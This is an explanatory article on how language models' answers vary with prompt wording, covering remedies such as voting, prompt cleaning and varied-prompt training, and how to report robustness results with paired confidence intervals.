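The simplest way to make answers steadier is to use the same instructions, option labels and layout every time. This removes the variation that the developer controls, but users will still word their questions differently. The model also remains as sensitive to prompt changes as before, so a fixed prompt may consistently produce a wrong answer that another prompt would have avoided. Searching for a better prompt has limited benefit because different wordings suit different questions.

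A developer can also have a model correct the text before answering. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), using the instructions for three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They searched for the misspellings ("Evaluane the sentiment") or word replacements ("Estimating the emotion") that most harmed a model's performance, then asked the same model to restore the original instruction.

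Misspellings in the instructions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large by 7.7%, or by 1.6% if the instructions were cleaned first. Replaced words reduced it by 17.4%, and cleaning only lowered that to 13.0%, probably because a replacement such as "Estimating" is a real word and doesn't look like an error. Both models are small and now old. A developer can clean an instruction once and reuse it for thousands of items, so cleaning adds little work.

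Questions need cleaning one at a time, and the results are less encouraging. In *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025), writing errors lowered accuracy on elementary mathematics from 82% to 79%, and accuracy was 78% after cleaning. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy was 4.6 percentage points lower on questions rewritten as casual speech than on the written originals. When they removed fillers such as "um" from the rewritten questions, the gap was 4.8 points. Adding fillers to written questions did lower accuracy, by 2.6 points, but the structure of the spoken sentences seems to have caused most of the drop on the rewritten questions.

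Cleaning the text can also change its meaning. If a typo turns "on demand" into "no demand", both versions are correct English, and the cleaning program may pick the wrong one. In a language exam, cleaning might correct the mistakes that the marker is supposed to count.

### Taking a majority vote

In a majority vote, also called self-consistency, software asks the same question several times and returns the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 70% of the time. "Yes" wins a vote of five runs if it comes up three, four or five times:

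10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or 84%.

If a model chooses between two answers and gives one of them in 70% of independent runs, two single runs disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Two majority votes of five runs each disagree 2 × 0.837 × 0.163 = 27% of the time. With 15 runs per vote, this falls to about 10%, but each answer costs 15 times as much as a single run.

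Voting improves accuracy only if the favored answer is right. On this question, it raises accuracy from 70% to 84% if "yes" is correct but lowers it from 30% to 16% if "no" is correct.

Voting also does little when the model is almost evenly divided. If it answers "yes" 55% of the time, two single runs disagree 49.5% of the time, and two five-run majority votes still disagree 48% of the time.

Voting also does not remove the effect of wording. Suppose a model answers "yes" 70% of the time to the original question but only 30% of the time to a paraphrase. Single runs of the two versions disagree 58% of the time, but votes on them disagree 73% of the time. Voting reduces the random variation in the answers to each version, which makes the effect of the paraphrase more visible.

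Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting does harm. Two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond 64 times. Compared with a single run, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because most of the losses were small. A question that a model gets right 10% of the time can lose at most 10 points, while one it gets right 60% of the time can gain up to 40.

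Strong agreement was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. On the questions where Llama's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right only 28.6% of the time. The test was very hard for these models, so the harm should be rarer for a model that usually answers correctly.

But such a model also has less to gain. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, had a second model pick the most consistent of several answers, a method similar to voting. With 15 answers per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 98% to 99.6%, but this used about 15 times as many tokens. With 20 answers per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on a reading test, which amounts to one more correct answer out of 250.

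### Averaging over wordings

To reduce the effect of wording, software can ask the question in several wordings and combine the answers. This again takes more computation with each added run. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with four others, using 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and eight small open models. The researchers varied only the format, such as capital letters, spacing and option labels, and measured the spread in accuracy over ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

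| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts the model's average leaning toward each option | Smaller spread on 6 of 8 models, and higher accuracy |
| Template ensemble | Averages the options' probabilities over several formats | Smaller spread on 4 of 8, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalizes answers that change when random tokens change | Worst average rank for correct answers |
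| Training on varied formats | Briefly trains the model on the same items in different formats | Smaller spread on only 1 of 8, but much higher accuracy |
| The same with a consistency penalty | Also penalizes different outputs for different formats | Larger spread and lower accuracy than without the penalty |

Batch calibration looks like the most efficient method because it needs no training and almost no extra computation. However, it assumes that the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the options. If 90% of a class deserves to pass, it will treat the model's frequent "pass" as a bias and fail too many students. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90% of the items, batch calibration fell from above the baseline to below it in the rankings.

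The template ensemble lost accuracy because one bad format can pull down the average. Suppose a question has two options, and three formats give the correct one probabilities of 60%, 60% and 5%. The average is 42%, so the ensemble picks the wrong option. A majority vote would pick the correct one, and voting works even when a commercial service hides the probabilities.

Seleznyov and colleagues therefore used such a vote for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, while accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each. Some of the reduction may come from averaging out chance, as in any vote. The larger models also had less to gain than Llama 3.1 8B, which had a spread of 16.1 points on the same tasks. On single tasks, though, the two larger models' spreads reached 8 to 10 points before voting.

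### Reasoning effort and worked examples

More reasoning effort uses more tokens and slows replies, and how much it helps depends on how the prompt was changed. In tests with meaningless text before the question, a little reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.4's worst losses. However, Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning barely reduced Claude's losses from typos. Hu and colleagues found that reasoning recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to typing errors but none of the loss from spoken phrasing. A model can often work out a misspelled word from context, but a loose retelling may omit a detail that reasoning cannot recover.

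In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models. Each model answered every problem in five tests eight times. With reasoning, the share of problems that the models got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. But two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model's wrong answers matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without it.

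Repeated runs are a weaker check on a reasoning model, because its mistakes are more likely to come back as the same wrong answer. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, across eight models and five tests, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. An outside check can catch some repeated mistakes, as LexGuard's solver does for legal conditions.

Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but they lengthen every prompt. They help most when a model would otherwise not follow the format. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) gave four examples to models that had no chatbot training and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with the examples, compared with 0.48 after training on one wording per task. Qwen3 8B rose from 0.43 to 0.66, slightly above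 the 0.63 it reached after the same training.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* reports that adding examples to a prompt did not make models more robust to typos. Adding examples also gives a developer more formatting choices to keep fixed, including the separator between examples.

### Training on varied prompts

A model that sees each task in many wordings during training may learn to ignore the differences. The extra work is done once, during training, rather than with every answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four small models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with unfamiliar kinds of task. Training on several wordings instead of one raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36, but several of the methods they tested lowered Llama 3.1 8B's worst score. Across all the methods, the gap between the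 best and worst wordings was still 40–57% of the average score.

These gains may not apply to a finished chatbot. Sadrieh and Štefánik started with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Seleznyov and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions, and training them on varied formats rarely reduced their spread. Hu and colleagues also found that light training did not remove the harm from typing errors and spoken phrasing.

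Sadrieh's master's thesis on prompt-agnostic training, submitted in July 2026, offers one reason why varied wordings help so little. In each training step, every wording of an item produces a small upward or downward adjustment for each of the model's parameters, and ordinary training averages these adjustments. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced opposite adjustments for 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

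Sadrieh's main remedy, Prompt-TIES, combines the suggestions differently:

1. For each wording, discard the smallest 20% of the suggested adjustments.
2. For each parameter, add up the increases and the decreases, and choose the direction with the larger total.
3. Average only the suggestions in that direction.

If three wordings suggest +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, ordinary training applies +0.2, while Prompt-TIES drops the −0.2 and applies +0.4.

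On the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variance of an item's score across wordings. It lowered Llama's average score somewhat but not Qwen's. It had no such advantage on the two 8B models, possibly because Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters there, and adjustments to those parameters may not combine in the same way. Even on the small models, scores for the best and worst wordings remained far apart, since the method mainly reduced variation within single items. A training run took six to ten hours, using one high-end chip for a small model and four for an 8B model.

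Sadrieh also looked at six items on which ordinary multi-wording training had left Llama's answers especially unstable. After Prompt-TIES, the model answered four of them the same way under every wording, though one of those four answers was wrong.

### Consistent moral verdicts

Google DeepMind researchers found a similar problem on a larger scale. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that it would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that nobody could fulfill both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint, then compared them in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training reinforced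 the arguments that won.

The researchers then tested the model on other moral questions. They also gave the untrained version four worked examples chosen for these tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options switched places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Reply accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
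| Model sided with the narrator in both versions of a dispute | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Model chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training more than halved the effect of option order, but the model became more willing to accept the assumptions in a question. For example, if a user asks how to stop a sister being selfish about her own car, a model that offers tactics has accepted that she is selfish. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the most readily available premise, which is the user's. On the fables, the only one of these tests with an agreed answer, the trained model was also slightly less accurate.

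The worked examples helped more on some measures and hurt more on others. They nearly eliminated the effect of option order and made the model side with the narrator less often, but the model accepted the user's framing more than five times as often. It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5 without examples. A developer who tested only the order of the options would have picked this version.

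The exact rates of accepting the user's framing are uncertain, because the model graded its own replies and nobody compared its grades with a person's. Grading by a larger model from the same family also showed an increase after training, of 4.3 points. The researchers trained only one size of model, once for each version of the method, but two variations of the training produced the same pattern.

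The improvement did not even carry over to option order in a different task. When the trained model chose the better of two human-written arguments, switching the order of the arguments changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

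## Reporting and comparing results

Readers can check a claim of robustness only if the report describes the test in enough detail to repeat it. They also need to know how many questions the test included, because a hundred are often too few to show whether a model is robust.

### What a report should contain

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the test | Readers may be using a different model with the same name |
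| Prompts | Full text, including system message and worked examples | The tester may have tuned the prompt for one model |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits | Extra effort can look like a better model |
| Runs | Runs per prompt and baseline disagreement | Chance can look like sensitivity to wording |
| Variants | Who wrote them, who checked them and how many failed | A changed meaning can look like a model's error |
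| Grading | Extraction rules, any model judge and its agreement with people | A grading error can look like a flip |
| Results per item | Every answer under every wording | Gains and losses cancel out |
| Summary | Average and worst case with intervals, and the response to answer-changing changes | One lucky figure can look typical |

The exact model version matters even in public rankings. Guha and colleagues note that Meta entered one version of a model in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbots' replies, and released a different one to the public. They also note that Google used an unusual prompting technique on MMLU and reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better when both were tested under the same conditions.

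Even the same version of a model can behave differently depending on who runs it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that some providers run compressed or misconfigured models. It advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps.

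Publishing every question lets others recheck the results, but future models may then learn the answers in training. A tester can instead publish the results for each question under a code number, with a small sample of the questions.

### One result, two reports

Here is an inadequate report of an invented result:

> We tested the model on 100 contract law questions and on paraphrases of them. It scored 80% on the originals and 74% on the paraphrases. The difference was not statistically significant, so the model is robust to rewording.

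An adequate report of the same result might read:

> We tested version 2.1 through the developer's own service on November 9–11, 2026, at medium reasoning effort. The service offers no temperature setting. Another model paraphrased 112 questions. Two lawyers answered the paraphrases without seeing the originals, and we kept the 100 for which both gave the official answer. We ran each prompt three times, alternating originals and paraphrases, and used the majority answer. A script found an answer letter on the last line of every reply. Accuracy fell by 6 points, from 80% to 74% (95% interval: a drop of 14 to a gain of 2), so we can't tell whether paraphrasing lowers the score. Twelve questions went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed on 4% of questions. Remedies fell the most, from 16 right out of 20 to 11, but we singled it out after seeing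 the results. We also altered a material fact in 40 other questions. The model had answered 32 of the originals correctly, and it gave the new correct answer to the altered versions of 24 of those (75%; interval 58–87%). The attached files contain all prompts and replies.

It is inadequate to report a failure to detect a drop in performance as proof that there is none. To claim robustness, a tester should decide beforehand how large a drop is acceptable, then show that the confidence interval excludes any larger drop. If the acceptable drop is 3 points and 18% of answers switch between right and wrong, this takes about 770 questions, even when the measured drop is zero.

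### Comparing answers to the same questions

To calculate the interval in the example, score each question −1 if it went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if it stayed the same:

1. The average change is (6 − 12) / 100 = −0.06, a drop of 6 points.
2. The average squared change is 18 / 100 = 0.18, so the variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764.
3. The standard error is √(0.1764 / 100) = 0.042, or 4.2 points.
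4. The 95% interval is −6 ± 1.96 × 4.2, which runs from −14.2 to +2.2.

A simpler check uses only the 18 questions that switched. If each were equally likely to switch either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur 24% of the time.

This method is called a paired comparison because it compares each question with its own paraphrase. Some questions are harder than others, and pairing removes that source of variation. If the tester had instead used 100 different questions for the second score, the standard error would have been 5.9 points and the interval would have run from −17.6 to +5.6. That design would have needed about twice as many questions in each group to match the paired test's precision.

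A reader can't work out the paired confidence interval from the two percentages alone. On a 100-question test, accuracy falls from 80% to 74% if six questions go from right to wrong and none go from wrong to right. The interval then runs from −10.7 to −1.3 percentage points, which excludes zero. Accuracy falls by the same amount if 26 questions go from right to wrong and 20 go from wrong to right, but the interval then runs from −19 to +7. Reports should therefore give the number of questions that changed in each direction.

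### Variants of one question are not separate questions

Suppose a tester writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, and the model gets 80% of the 1,000 answers right. Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of ±2.5 points. But a model that doesn't know a legal rule will probably miss most paraphrases of a question about it, so the ten answers provide much less information than ten separate questions would. The equivalent number of independent answers is

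total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variants per question and r is the correlation between answers to variants of the same question. If r is 0.6, the 1,000 answers are worth 1,000 / 6.4, or about 156. The correct interval is ±6.3 points.

The easiest remedy is to average each question's results, then calculate the interval from the 100 averages. Another is to use a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates a separate difficulty for each question. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. It found that the mixed models estimated uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

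### How many wordings to test

Testing many prompts is expensive. Mizrahi and colleagues had an average of 175 to 240 valid paraphrases per task on two of their benchmarks. They tried each on only 100 sampled questions and still needed about 6.5 million answers. They left commercial models out of the main experiment partly because running it all on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

For estimating average accuracy, extra wordings soon stop helping. The table continues the example above, with 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6.

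| Questions | Wordings of each | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.0 points |

If a robustness test is limited to 400 answers, it is better to ask 200 questions in two wordings each than 400 questions in one randomly chosen wording each. The 400-question design gives the most precise average, but it can't show whether rewording a question would change the answer.

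A small sample of wordings also gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between them. If the scores roughly follow a normal curve, a standard deviation estimated from five wordings is typically off by about a third, and from 20 by about a sixth. A small sample is much worse at finding rare failures. A tester needs 59 randomly chosen wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 5%.

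### Choosing a summary for a use

Average accuracy over many wordings is usually the best figure for choosing a general chatbot, since its users will phrase their questions in many ways. A developer who will put every question into one fixed instruction can instead compare the accuracy each model reaches with its best wording. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking that wording on new questions, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

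They also propose a combined score:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

Suppose one model scores 90% with its best prompt wording and 76% on average across wordings, while another scores 83% and 80%. The second has the higher combined score, 0.81 compared with 0.77, even though its best result is lower. The combined score is convenient for ranking models, but it's a poor guide to safety because it ignores how a model performs with the worst wording.

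Worst cases matter more when individuals rely on the answers. A tenant facing eviction asks a question once, in their own words, and gains nothing from the model's good answers to other people. Guha and colleagues give a medical example of an average hiding poor results for one group. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a system for detecting collapsed lungs on X-rays scored 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, who still needed treatment. A legal test could report results for the worst-served group of users and the worst tenth of questions.

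A model used for marking or judging needs to be stable on each item, because increases and decreases that cancel out in the average still affect individual students. The report should include how many marks or verdicts changed, by how much, and how well they agree with those of human markers.

How much instability is acceptable also depends on whether anyone checks the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone.

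### What researchers report in practice

Most papers that introduce benchmarks have given no measure of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 41% graded answers only by exact matching, which can mark a correct answer wrong because its format differs.

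These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it may not reflect practice since 2024. Bean and colleagues recommend adding reworded questions to benchmarks, because exams written for people rarely include the same question in different words.

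Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on web research and airline customer service, running each task five times and also in five paraphrases. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely between models, and the newest generally did modestly better. Overall reliability, which also covered repeatability and how well the agents estimated their chances of success, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months.

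One measure of robustness to paraphrasing is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. In the contract law example, this gives 74/80, or 0.93. Like the accuracy drop, it misses changes from right to wrong that are offset by changes from wrong to right. Because of the cap, chance losses lower the score but chance gains can't raise it above 1, so even a model unaffected by wording would average slightly below 1. The airline test had only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors, so a single task is worth almost four percentage points.

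Error bars also need a label saying what they represent. Rabanser and colleagues draw theirs one standard error on either side of the result. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a British and American government test, shows 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data.

### Official guidance and law

The most detailed American guidance is still voluntary. NIST announced a draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31. The International Network was still citing that draft in July.

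Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on research by Rabanser and colleagues, quotes some of the NIST draft's advice. The draft suggests publishing results for each item as well as averages, and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the effect of prompt format. It treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, whereas the Princeton comment calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. That requirement makes sense for marking or judging, where the consistency of each answer matters, but a tester who needs only an average will usually learn more by spending the money on extra questions.

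The International Network's guidance covers much of the checklist above, including full logs, repeated runs and checks of model judges against people. But it focuses on measuring what models can do, and much of its advice on prompts is about tuning them. It recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results on another, with 20–30% of the items kept for the final test as a starting point. On a 100-question exam, that leaves only 20–30 questions, too few to measure a small drop in performance.

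Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. These systems can include those that grade students or help judges interpret the law. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect them. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or specifies which rewordings to test, so two providers could both report "robustness" after very different tests.

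The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to the International Network, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results apply outside the test. A score from a single undisclosed prompt would be poor evidence that an evaluation meets either requirement.
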